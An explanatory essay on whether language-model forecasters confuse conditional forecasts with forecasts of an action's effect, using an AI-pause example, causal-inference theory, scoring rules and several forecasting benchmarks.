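# Do language models confuse conditional and unconditional forecasts?

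## How does a forecast of what an action would do differ from an ordinary forecast?

An ordinary forecast gives the probability of a future event, such as an 8% chance of a recession this year. People making a decision usually want to know how much an action would change the probability of an event. For example, a minister considering a new law wants to know how much it would change the probability of the harm it targets. That change can differ greatly from the ordinary forecast, even when the forecaster makes no mistakes.

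AI forecasters now make both kinds of forecast. They are language models, usually with search and a fixed procedure around them, that give probabilities for future events. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rates these systems as equal to or better than top human forecasters on traditional questions. Questions with an "if" are harder to judge, partly because "if" can introduce either evidence or an action, and the wording usually doesn't show which.

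FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, gives an example in its 2026 post *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. The post's author imagined being a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a legislative pause on training the most capable AI models. The author asked Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, how likely it was that an event primarily due to AI would do more than $1 billion in damage. Opus 5 answered about 62% if the US legislated a pause before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it did not.

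Those numbers would be misleading as advice against a pause. They put the risk about eight times higher with a pause, but Opus 5's stated reasons don't attribute any of the harm to the law itself. It gave a pause only a 1.5% chance, because an accelerationist executive and a Republican Congress would have to reverse themselves within weeks. It wrote that a world with a pause is "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock", and that shock would cause both the law and the damage. FutureSearch considered the forecast well reasoned and concluded, "The problem is not the forecaster, it is the question." The company has an interest in that diagnosis because it sells an alternative, which it calls decision forecasts, but the arithmetic supports the diagnosis.

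### Evidence, effects and what might have been

An unconditional forecast, P(Y), is the probability of an outcome Y (the disaster) given only what the forecaster knows now. A conditional forecast, P(Y | X), is the probability of Y in the worlds where a condition X (the law) turns out to hold. Probability theory defines it as the ratio P(X and Y) / P(X). Among all the futures in which the law passes, for whatever reason, this is the share in which the disaster also happens.

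An interventional forecast, written P(Y | do(X)) in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, is the probability of the outcome if someone made the condition true by acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) says the notation's resemblance to an ordinary conditional probability is misleading, because do(X) is not an event in the original probability model. Computing the forecast requires changing the model. When a forecaster merely observes X, it came about in its usual way, so the observation is evidence about X's causes and their other effects. An intervention overrides the usual causes. On a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, it deletes every arrow that points into X and leaves the others alone.

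A counterfactual is about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen, had one thing been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from an intervention with a medical example. If doctors give a patient a drug and see that she does not recover, the probability that she recovered, given all this, is zero. But suppose we know only that a patient did not recover, and want to know whether she would have recovered had she taken the drug. The answer is not automatically zero, and the drug's general success rate may also be wrong, because her failure to recover makes it less likely that she received the drug and more likely that she has a weak immune system. A sound answer accounts for both by first updating on the observations, then setting the treatment to "received the drug", and then working out whether she would have recovered.

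Pearl's *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* sorts questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). Association covers both P(Y) and P(Y | X), such as the probability of a disease given a symptom. Whether an aspirin will cure a headache is a question of intervention, and whether the aspirin stopped yesterday's headache is a counterfactual question. A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but information from a lower level is not enough to answer questions above it. Sales data alone cannot show what would happen if a shop doubled its price, because customers would change their behaviour in response. An experiment alone cannot answer the counterfactual, because nobody can re-run it on patients who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. A forecaster might therefore make flawless conditional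 forecasts and still need a view of what causes what before it could advise anyone on an action.

### A law that lowers the risk and appears to raise it

Opus 5's account of the pause, with one more arrow for whatever the law itself does, gives this diagram:

```
          shock
         /     \
        v       v
      law ---> damage
```

The numbers below are purely illustrative. They land close to Opus 5's answers by design, and nobody estimated them.

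| | Chance that the law passes | Chance of damage with the law | Chance of damage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock (2% likely) | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| No shock (98% likely) | 0.3% | 5% | 6.5% |

In both rows, the law slightly reduces the probability of damage. The law passes after a shock in 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2% of futures and without one in 0.98 × 0.003 = 0.294%. That makes about 1.5% of futures in total, and a shock has occurred in 80.3% of those. The conditional forecast of damage given the law is therefore 0.803 × 75% + 0.197 × 5%, or about 61%. Where the law does not pass, a shock has occurred in only 0.8% of futures, and the same calculation gives a conditional forecast of about 7%.

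To get the interventional forecasts, we delete the arrow from shock to law. Someone now imposes the law whether or not there is a shock, so the law is no longer evidence about shocks, and their probability stays at 2%. The chance of damage is 0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.4% with the law and 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 6.5% ≈ 8.0% without it. The law therefore cuts the risk by about a fifth, even though the conditional forecast of damage is more than eight times as high with the law as without it. The unconditional forecast is 7.9%, almost the same as the interventional forecast without the law, because the law rarely passes.

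Both calculations use the same four damage probabilities, and only the weights differ. With s standing for whether a shock occurs:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, s) × P(s | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, s) × P(s)

The conditional forecast weights each row using how common shocks are among worlds with the law (80%), while the interventional forecast uses how common they are in general (2%). The interventional formula is valid here because the shock is the only common cause in the diagram. If the diagram left out other common causes, this formula would also give a wrong answer.

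The shock is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. It can make them strongly correlated even if the action has no effect. Suppose the law in the example did nothing, so that damage had an 80% chance after a shock and a 6.5% chance otherwise, with or without the law. The conditional forecasts would then be about 66% with the law and 7% without it, a slightly wider gap than before.

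The problem is older than language models. In 2022, dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* described it in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a probability. One market, which used internet points, put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone anywhere in Ukraine, and the implied chance without a declaration was 5.4%. These prices fit two explanations. Traders may have feared that a no-fly zone would make NATO and Russian planes clash and the conflict escalate, which dynomight thought was probably the right interpretation. Or they may have thought a declaration would reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and might also send tanks.

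An outcome can also cause the condition, with no common cause involved. In another of dynomight's examples, rising emissions frighten voters into demanding a climate treaty. The treaty has no effect, but anyone who learns that it became law should think it more likely that emissions rose. This may partly apply to Opus 5's question, because FutureSearch's wording doesn't require the disaster to come after the law. A billion-dollar accident that provoked the pause would therefore count towards the 62%.

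Fixing the order of events would remove that problem but not the confounder. Alexander gives the example of a forecaster in 2025 who wonders whether a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026. It could be, simply because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and then persist. The forecast would not show whether voting for them helps or hurts the economy.

The pause case has a further mismatch, because the imagined policymaker decides whether to *back* a pause, which is a different event from Congress passing it. When the law has a 1.5% chance of passing, one person's support may hardly change the risk, whatever the law would do once in force. The effect of a pause also depends on whether it is compared with no law or with a milder one. The causal target is the exact causal question, including the outcome, the population and the comparison. The 62% and 8%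 figures leave most of it unspecified.

### Five errors

A forecaster can go wrong in several ways when several quantities are involved. The table shows how the five errors that matter most for language models would affect the illustrative example.

| Error | What the asker wanted | Correct answer | Answer with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the condition | Chance of damage in worlds where the law passes | 61% | 7.9% |
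| Giving the probability that both events happen | Chance of damage in worlds where the law passes | 61% | 0.9% |
| Reading an action as evidence | Chance of damage if someone imposed the law | 6.4% | 61% |
| Giving an effect when the asker wanted evidence | Chance of damage in worlds where the law passes | 61% | 6.4% |
| Answering a counterfactual while discarding the observations | Chance that damage which happened without the law would have happened with it | 78%, on an assumption explained below | 6.4% |

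A forecaster who ignores the condition gives the unconditional forecast for both branches. Sometimes that is right, because some conditions have no bearing on the outcome. A different error is to give the probability that both events happen, which leaves out the division in the definition of P(Y | X). The law and the damage together cannot be more likely than the law alone, so this answer can never exceed the law's probability of 1.5%, however closely the two are related. The error also violates coherence, which requires a forecaster's probabilities to fit together under the rules of probability. An unconditional forecast has to lie between the two conditional ones, but here the branches would be 0.9% and 7.0%, both below the unconditional 7.9%. A checker can notice that without knowing anything about AI policy. Ignoring the condition is harder to catch, because giving the same answer for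 both branches is coherent and implies only that the law and the damage are unrelated.

Reading an action as evidence means answering a question about its effect with what it would reveal about the world in which someone takes it. Philosophers have argued over this for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency gives her migraines and also makes her eat bananas, which she enjoys. In the encyclopedia's example, her chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and 12% on days when she does not. If she treats eating a banana as evidence, she should abstain. But bananas do not cause her migraines. If she intervenes on whether she eats one, her chance of a migraine is 26% either way, so she may as well enjoy the banana. The encyclopedia's *Causal Decision Theory* calls an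 act that is good news but brings about nothing good "auspicious but not efficacious", whereas eating the banana is bad news but causes no harm.

If Cheryl knows that she is choosing freely, the deficiency no longer explains her choice, and the conditional and interventional probabilities coincide. Some philosophers use this argument to defend evidence-based decisions. An outside forecaster, such as an adviser, can't assume that the two probabilities coincide without knowing how the decision will come about. Opus 5, for example, had to guess why Congress might enact a pause.

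Giving a causal forecast when someone needs an ordinary conditional one is also a mistake, though it gets less attention. A bond trader who hears that the pause has just passed wants to know what else must be going on, so 61% is the useful number. If a model has learned to warn everyone about correlation and causation and answers 6.4%, it would leave the trader badly exposed. Training models to always give the causal answer therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

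A counterfactual forecast must also account for what actually happened. Suppose that no law passed, the disaster happened, and we want to know whether it would have happened with the law in place. The disaster is evidence of a shock, raising the probability that one occurred from 0.8% to about 9%. It also shows that this particular world was prone to disaster. If the law can only prevent disasters and never causes one, then 75 of every 80 disasters after a shock would still have happened with the law, as would 5 of every 6.5 without a shock. The weighted average is about 78%. A forecaster who ignored the observations would instead give 6.4%, the forecast for a world we know nothing about yet.

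Without the assumption, the answer in the example could be anywhere from about 6% to 78%. Such wide ranges are normal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's asbestos example, 11% of exposed people develop lung cancer and 6% of unexposed people do. For one exposed man who has the disease, the probability that he would not have developed it without exposure could be anywhere from 45% to 100%. A test with a single correct counterfactual number therefore has to provide more information than a table of frequencies.

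Some of these errors are hard to distinguish using only one answer. A model that gives a 7% chance of damage under the law may have ignored the condition, or it may have forecast what the law would do. Asking for forecasts both with and without the law helps in principle, because a model that ignores the condition would answer 7.9% both times, while one that forecasts what the law would do would answer 6.4% with it and 8.0% without it. But a difference that small could easily be lost in the ordinary variation between runs of the model.

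### Whose mistake was the 62%?

FutureSearch says it asked Opus 5 for P(B | A) and P(B | not A), where A is the pause and B is the disaster. This is the notation for conditional forecasts, and Opus 5 gave conditional forecasts and explained where the high number came from. So 62% may be a correct answer to the question as worded. It may also be a poor estimate of the conditional probability, since Opus 5 could be overestimating how often a pause would be caused by a shock. That would be an ordinary forecasting mistake, not a confusion of evidence with effects.

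A policymaker who takes the gap between 62% and 8% as the effect of the law has either asked the wrong question or misread the answer. If the prompt had been "How would passing this law change the risk?", a model that answered 62% would clearly have been treating an action as evidence. Whether a model has confused the two kinds of forecast therefore depends on what the user asked, and everyday wording often leaves that unclear. Either the trader or the minister could ask, "What happens to AI risk if Congress passes a pause?"

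### Why only one branch ever gets a score

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score for a yes-or-no question.

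The Brier score remains popular because it rewards honesty. If an event has true probability p and a forecaster says f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when f equals p. Simpler rules lack this property. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that a forecaster whose score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome does best by always saying 0% or 100%.

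A conditional question has two branches, one where the condition is met and one where it isn't, and only one of them can be scored. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), by the forecasting website Metaculus, gives an example about Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Metaculus community put the chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion at 56% if the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and at 44% if it did not. If Bing falls short, Metaculus scores only the 44% forecast. Similarly, prediction markets return conditional bets when the condition isn't met.

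This is a severe limit for the pause. Opus 5 estimates a 98.5% chance that the 62% forecast will never be scored. The forecast for the branch without the law will probably be scored, but it is nearly useless for detecting the confusion. Because the law is rare, its absence provides little information, so the conditional and interventional forecasts in that branch are nearly equal. In the illustrative example, they are 7.1% and 8.0%. A forecaster who gave the interventional forecast instead of the conditional one would worsen their expected Brier score by less than 0.0001.

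If the law did pass, a forecaster would get a better score for giving the minister the wrong number. Damage follows in 61% of the worlds where the law passes, so a forecaster who says 61% can expect a Brier score of about 0.24. One who gives the correct effect, 6.4%, can expect about 0.54, much worse than someone who says 50% to everything. The score is working as intended, because it measures forecasts of what will happen in the worlds where the law passes. A developer who trained or selected AI forecasters on such scores alone would reward skill at estimating P(Y | X), and could not tell whether the forecasters could also estimate P(Y | do(X)).

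No scoring rule can fix this for a single case, because the effect of a treatment on one unit is the difference between its outcome with the treatment and its outcome with the alternative, and nobody can observe both. The statistician Paul Holland (1986) named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. For example, a ten-year-old can spend the year on a new arithmetic programme or on the standard one, but not both. We can flick a light switch both ways, but comparing the results gives the switch's effect only if we assume that the bulb behaves the same from one moment to the next.

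Holland's statistical solution estimates a treatment's average effect across many units instead of its effect on a single one. Some units get the treatment, others get the alternative, and the two groups are compared. If a coin flip decides which units are treated, the factors that usually decide it have no influence, so the difference between the groups is, on average, the effect of the treatment. This method can't test a forecast of what a pause in AI training would do in the United States, because there is only one United States and the decision won't be made by coin flip. Checking a causal forecast requires many comparable cases, or a setting where the same history can be run twice.

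## How good are models' conditional forecasts of real events?

On questions without an "if", the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing benchmark of questions about future events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast, and so were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. In September, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). In an earlier cup, people took the first two places and an AI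 came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

Good Judgment, a company whose superforecasters work for clients, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human baseline dates from July 2024, when superforecasters answered once, largely alone and with little updating, although they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to estimate how the two groups would compare, and it concedes that the estimate gets less reliable with time. The Metaculus Cup doesn't depend on that baseline, because people and AI systems compete on the same questions. However, Astral Codex Ten cautions that luck plays a large part in any such contest.

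Some of this skill may not carry over to conditional questions. One ForecastBench leaderboard supplies models with market forecasts, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that several models copied them (*How well can large language models predict the future?*, October 2025). The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. Good Judgment complains that nobody has checked whether today's leading systems do something similar. If they do, conditional questions would expose it, because prediction markets rarely offer them, so there would usually be no price to copy.

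### The one direct test

The most direct evidence is a test that people at the Forecasting Research Institute described to Alexander. About a year before his November 2026 post, the institute gave models conditional questions, and the models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Alexander describes the problem as "some kind of weird misunderstanding" in which the models didn't entirely grasp the concept.

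A search found no account of this test from the institute itself. Alexander doesn't name the models or give any questions or scores, so it's unclear from his summary which error they made. His description would fit a model that ignored the condition or one that gave the probability of both events happening. Conditional questions may also just be harder, and he gives no human scores on the same questions.

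The wording could matter too. Alexander's example of a conditional question asks how a Democratic win would *affect* the chances of a stock market crash, although he later separates conditional from causal forecasts. If the institute's questions had similar wording, a model that sensibly estimated the effect would have lost points, because the score depends on what happens when the condition is met.

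The test is also old for this field. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best model on ForecastBench, with a score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, and models have since closed that gap. Alexander asked the experts whether models would suddenly become good at conditional forecasting once they were smart enough, but they expected gradual improvement. They thought models were still worse at it than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how models compared with an average smart person. The institute expects to have a better measure within a few months. FutureSearch and two other companies, Preseen and Mantic, already offer conditional forecasts.

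### What a model takes "if" to mean

The wording of conditionals could cause misunderstanding. People don't treat "if A, then B" as simply a statement about P(B | A). "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds odd even when the TV almost certainly works, because the socks have nothing to do with it.

*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) tested whether models react in the same way. It used 144 "if" statements from an earlier psychology experiment, set in twelve everyday scenarios. In one scenario, Nicole has sensitive skin and wants a tan. The first half of a statement can support the second (if she sunbathes, she will get sunburned), count against it (if she sunbathes, she will stay pale), or be irrelevant to it (if she knows what a computer is, she will get sunburned). The researchers told each model to suppose the first half was true and asked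 for the probability of the second. Separately, they asked how probable and how acceptable the whole statement was.

The models were two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Both P(B | A) and whether the statement's two halves were related influenced most of the models, but unevenly. When the halves were unrelated, raising P(B | A) from 0% to 100% raised the larger Qwen model's rating of the whole statement by only about 21 points out of 100, compared with 65 for the larger Llama model. Whether the halves were related had almost no effect on that Llama model's ratings unless the prompt included worked examples or told it to reason step by step. People combined the two considerations more systematically than the models did, and the larger models weren't consistently closer to people than the smaller ones were.

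The larger Qwen model gave nearly the same ratings whether the researchers asked about probability or acceptability. Its answers to "How probable is it that if A, then B?" were therefore quite different from P(B | A). This is closest to the error of reporting A's effect on B when the asker wanted to know what A indicates about B, since the model rated statements lower when A didn't support B. The errors aren't quite the same, because A can support B by causing it or by being a sign of it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may read the question better, but "Suppose A happens. How likely is B?" is still a safer way to ask for a conditional forecast.

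### Whether models move far enough

A model can understand the condition and still give it too little weight. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) tests for this with EvolveCast, which uses real news instead of hypothetical conditions. Updating on news is similar to conditional forecasting because both require working out how much a new fact changes the probability of an outcome.

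The researchers matched 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with news articles to make 1,613 question-article pairs. They asked each model for a forecast as of the day the question opened, and another as of the day of the article, with a snippet of the article in the prompt. They then compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period. They used the community's forecast rather than the actual outcome because the outcome doesn't show how much a given piece of news should have changed a forecast.

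The models often moved their forecasts too little or in the wrong direction. Yuan and colleagues classified each change as up, down or no real change. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, matched the community in 35% of cases, and the other five matched it in 22% to 34%. Random guessing would match 33% of the time. Models did better when the researchers asked only which way the news should move the forecast, without asking for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter model then rose from 34% to 49%. So the model could often tell which way the evidence pointed, but couldn't change its probability accordingly.

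Part of the shortfall may come from the study's design. The community had seen everything that happened between the two dates, while the model usually saw one snippet, so it had less reason to change its forecast. But when Yuan and colleagues gave the models all the matched articles, the two larger reasoning models did worse. The models' 1-to-10 answer scale was also too coarse to show small updates.

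A model that moves its forecast too little is partly ignoring the condition. Its conditional forecast would be too close to its unconditional one, so the 61% chance of damage given the law in the earlier example might come out as 30%. But EvolveCast covers only small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters. When FutureSearch asked Opus 5 about the pause, it forecast 62% with a pause and 8% without one. Combined with its 1.5% chance of a pause, these answers imply an unconditional forecast of about 9%, so the condition moved its forecast by more than 50 points. This is only one question, but it suggests that the strongest models don't overlook conditions, though they may mishandle them in other ways.

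### ForecastBench's lost pairs

ForecastBench used to include questions about two events at once. In its original design (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), models received 1,000 questions every two weeks. Half were ordinary questions, and half were combination questions, which paired two ordinary ones from the same source. For each pair, the model gave the probabilities that both events would happen, only the first would, only the second would, and neither would.

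They were meant to test whether models accounted for how events are related. Whether the S&P 500 reaches a record high probably has nothing to do with whether Spain wins the World Cup, so a forecaster can multiply the two probabilities to get the chance of both. That wouldn't work for a record high and a US recession, because a recession makes a record less likely.

No person ever answered the combination questions. Expert forecasters are expensive, so Karger and colleagues asked them only ordinary questions and multiplied the answers, as if every pair were unrelated. Even with that handicap, people won easily:

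| Forecaster | Brier score, ordinary questions | Brier score, ordinary and combination questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| General public (median) | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4o | 0.137 | 0.130 |

Karger and colleagues (2025) reported these scores for models that reasoned step by step and saw the market forecasts. Scores on combination questions should be lower, because most of the four combinations are unlikely. A forecaster who knows nothing would score 0.25 by answering 50% to every ordinary question, and 0.1875 by answering 25% to each of the four combinations. The human scores fell by about a fifth, roughly as expected. GPT-4o's fell only slightly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose, even though Claude had matched the public on ordinary questions. Claude would probably have done better by multiplying its own forecasts for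 the ordinary questions.

The models of 2024 were weak at joint forecasts, but joint forecasts differ from conditional ones. A model could give excellent joint forecasts and still answer "How likely is A if B happens?" with the joint probability of A and B. Combination questions can't reveal that error, because the joint probability is their correct answer.

Joint forecasts are also poor at revealing whether a model ignores the condition, because when the condition is rare, a large error in the conditional forecast may barely change the joint forecast. In the law example, the chance of both the law and the damage is about 0.9%. A forecaster who thinks the two are unrelated would multiply 1.5% by 7.9% and answer 0.1%. This error worsens the expected Brier score by less than 0.0001, even though the forecaster puts the chance of damage given the law at 7.9% instead of 61%.

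The combination questions had been removed by October 2025, when Bastani and colleagues described rounds of 500 ordinary questions. The parity result of July 2026 therefore doesn't cover joint events, let alone conditional ones. The institute's planned changes for autumn 2026 include a new round with superforecasters and questions about quantities, but not the return of combination questions.

### Checking forecasts against each other

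Coherence offers a way to test conditional forecasts without waiting for anything to happen. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models logically related questions in separate queries and checked whether the answers fitted together. They used ten rules. The simplest is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Three rules involve conditional forecasts, and the most basic of them is the definition of conditional probability, rearranged:

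P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates, a 60% chance of a recession if it does, and a 40% chance of both. The first two answers imply a 30% chance of both, so the three answers are inconsistent.

To measure how bad a mismatch is, Paleka and colleagues imagine a market that uses the model's answers as its opening prices. A trader can move each price and later gets paid according to how much closer the move brought it to the truth. In this example, a trader could move the three prices to about 53%, 65% and 35%, which do fit together. The trader then makes about 1.1 cents for each dollar of the market's subsidy if there is a cut and a recession, the same if there is a cut without a recession, and the same if there is no cut, in which case the market cancels the conditional bet. This guaranteed profit is the violation score.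 With j for the joint probability that the first two answers imply, and k for the one the model states, it is

V = −2 ln( √(j × k) + √((1 − j) × (1 − k)) )

Here j is 0.30 and k is 0.40, so V is 0.011. Paleka and colleagues count a V of 0.01 or more as a failure. A V of 0.01 is about as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

The tests covered versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1. For each rule, most models answered 200 sets of questions based on forecasting websites and 300 based on news articles. One of the best reasoning models of the time, o1-mini, failed the conditional check on 41% of the website sets and 66% of the news sets. But it also failed the check on an event and its opposite more than half the time. It had trouble giving consistent probabilities in general, so it is hard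 to attribute its conditional failures to a misunderstanding of "if".

The conditional check was the best guide to accuracy. On the website questions, forecasters' average violation had a correlation of 0.92 with their Brier score, so the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. On the news questions, the correlation was 0.71. With a second measure of violations, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.69. These figures come from only about a dozen combinations of model and prompt. As Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, better models are likely to be both more coherent and more accurate, so part of the correlation may reflect general ability.

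They also tried to improve accuracy by asking GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusting its answers to be more coherent. The adjusted forecasts followed the chosen coherence rules more closely, but they weren't reliably more accurate or more consistent with other coherence rules. Training a model on coherence alone could therefore make it more coherent without making it more accurate.

The conditional check can detect when a model mistakenly gives the joint probability instead of the conditional one. If the condition has a 50% chance and the correct conditional forecast is 60%, the joint probability is 30%. A model that gave 30% for both the conditional and the joint probability would get a violation score of 0.033, well over the limit. The check can miss the same mistake when the condition is unlikely. A model that gave 1.5% for the law, 0.9% for damage given the law and 0.9% for both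 would score only 0.007 and pass. A model would also pass, with a violation score of zero, if it always ignored the condition and multiplied the two events' separate probabilities to get the joint probability.

Newer models' forecasts are still not always coherent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen newer models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. One model gave 40% and 38.3% for two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 78.3%, but gave 81.7% for the two combined.

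The measure of incoherence is the smallest margin within which every answer could be adjusted to make the whole set coherent. It averaged 0.2 percentage points for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, although some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training. More coherent models again tended to be more accurate. But GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released in August 2025, was more coherent than several much stronger models, so coherence doesn't simply follow from capability.

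In further experiments, the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's answers depended on how the questions were put. Its answers became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks at once, or an irrelevant remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. The incoherence almost vanished when all fourteen questions about a stock were in a single prompt instead of being asked separately, but most users ask their questions one at a time.

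Andrews and Sarkar didn't ask for forecasts of one event given another, but their results make it plausible that today's models would still give forecasts that violate the conditional rule when asked for each part in a separate session, and forecasts that mostly satisfy it when they can see all the parts.

### A coherent forecaster can still give the wrong advice

Perfect coherence would not solve the policymaker's problem. In the example of the law, a forecaster might give 1.5% for the law, 61% for damage with it, 7.1% for damage without it and 7.9% for damage overall. These answers satisfy every rule that Paleka and colleagues use. Suppose a minister asks how likely damage would be if the government imposed the law, and the forecaster says 61% again. The correct answer is 6.4%, but the forecaster still passes every check because none of the ten rules tests forecasts of what an action would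 do.

Adding a rule for such forecasts would hardly help. The law passes anyway in about 1.5% of futures, and the damage happens in about 0.9% and doesn't happen in about 0.6%. Imposing the law changes nothing in these futures. In the other 98.5%, the law would not have passed, and the forecaster's other answers are consistent with damage in none or all of them if it were imposed. Probability theory therefore only requires the answer to lie between 0.9% and 99.4%, a range that includes both 6.4% and 61%.

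The correlation between coherence and accuracy doesn't help either, because a forecaster can get a better accuracy score by treating the law as evidence of a shock.

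## Can models forecast the effect of an intervention where the answer can be checked?

Researchers can find out what an action did by replaying a simulated world with and without it, or by running a randomised experiment. Experiments give noisier results than simulations, but they measure effects in the real world.

Recent models beat simple guesses in both settings, but neither setting has yet shown whether models can tell an action's effect apart from what the action reveals.

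### A strategy game with two endings

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, simulates a world with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which rival civilisations found cities, research technologies and fight wars. Computer players control every side. The researchers stop each game at turn 60 and describe its state in a written world report. A sample report has about 300 lines of text and six maps. It covers each civilisation's government, treasury, cities, technologies and army, and how they have changed since the game began.

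The model sees only the report and forecasts the state of the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. In one pair of questions, it forecasts whether the Komi civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240 and how many it will have.

To test a causal forecast, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy and let it play on. This change is an intervention in Pearl's sense. They give the model the condition with its questions, then compare its forecasts with what happens in the edited game.

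Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, but sees no obvious reason why the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting should be different in the real world. They might differ because Freeciv has fixed, public rules and rule-based computer players. A model may have read exactly what a change of government does in the game, but there is no manual for what AI companies would do after a pause.

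Lee and colleagues report full results for nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. All nine could read the reports, with Brier scores below 0.032 on questions about turn 60 itself. They did much worse on questions about the future. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, with no edit, their average scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did worse than always answering 50%. The average across the models rose from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.264 at turn 270. There is no useful human standard for comparison yet. Ten people tried 24 of the questions about quantities, and their pooled forecasts were about as accurate as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

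### Two edits and what they gained

Lee and colleagues tried two edits. One switched a civilisation's government to a Republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury. They measured each model's "gain", which is how much closer its conditional forecast came to the outcome in the edited game than its baseline forecast, made without the condition. Both forecasts face the same altered outcome. For a yes-or-no question with baseline forecast b, conditional forecast c and outcome y in the edited game, the gain in Brier score is

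gain = (b − y)² − (c − y)²

The average gain was positive for all nine models on both edits, ranging from +0.029 to +0.057 for the Republic and from +0.013 to +0.062 for the gold. The models therefore didn't ignore the condition, and on average they moved their forecasts in a helpful direction.

A poor conditional forecast can still produce a positive gain. If the event has a true probability q in the edited game, the expected gain is (b − q)² − (c − q)². Suppose the baseline forecast b is 50% and the edit raises the true probability to 80%. A model whose conditional forecast c is 56%, only a fifth of the way there, has an expected gain of 0.032, which is within the range for the Republic. Many of the baseline forecasts in Freeciv were also poor, which left more room for improvement.

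Some of the gain from the gold may come from simple arithmetic. In the sample report, the richest civilisation had 455 gold at turn 60, so an extra 500 would more than double its treasury. A model could improve its forecast of the treasury a few turns later just by adding 500, without predicting what a civilisation would do with the money.

### The placebo test

Lee and colleagues also ran a placebo test on a tenth model, Claude Opus 4.5. On the Republic questions, its Brier score was 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with an empty condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the real condition. The scores support their conclusion that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". But 0.360 is much worse than always answering 50%, and they say in their appendix that the real condition sharply worsened performance. That seems hard to reconcile with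 nine positive gains.

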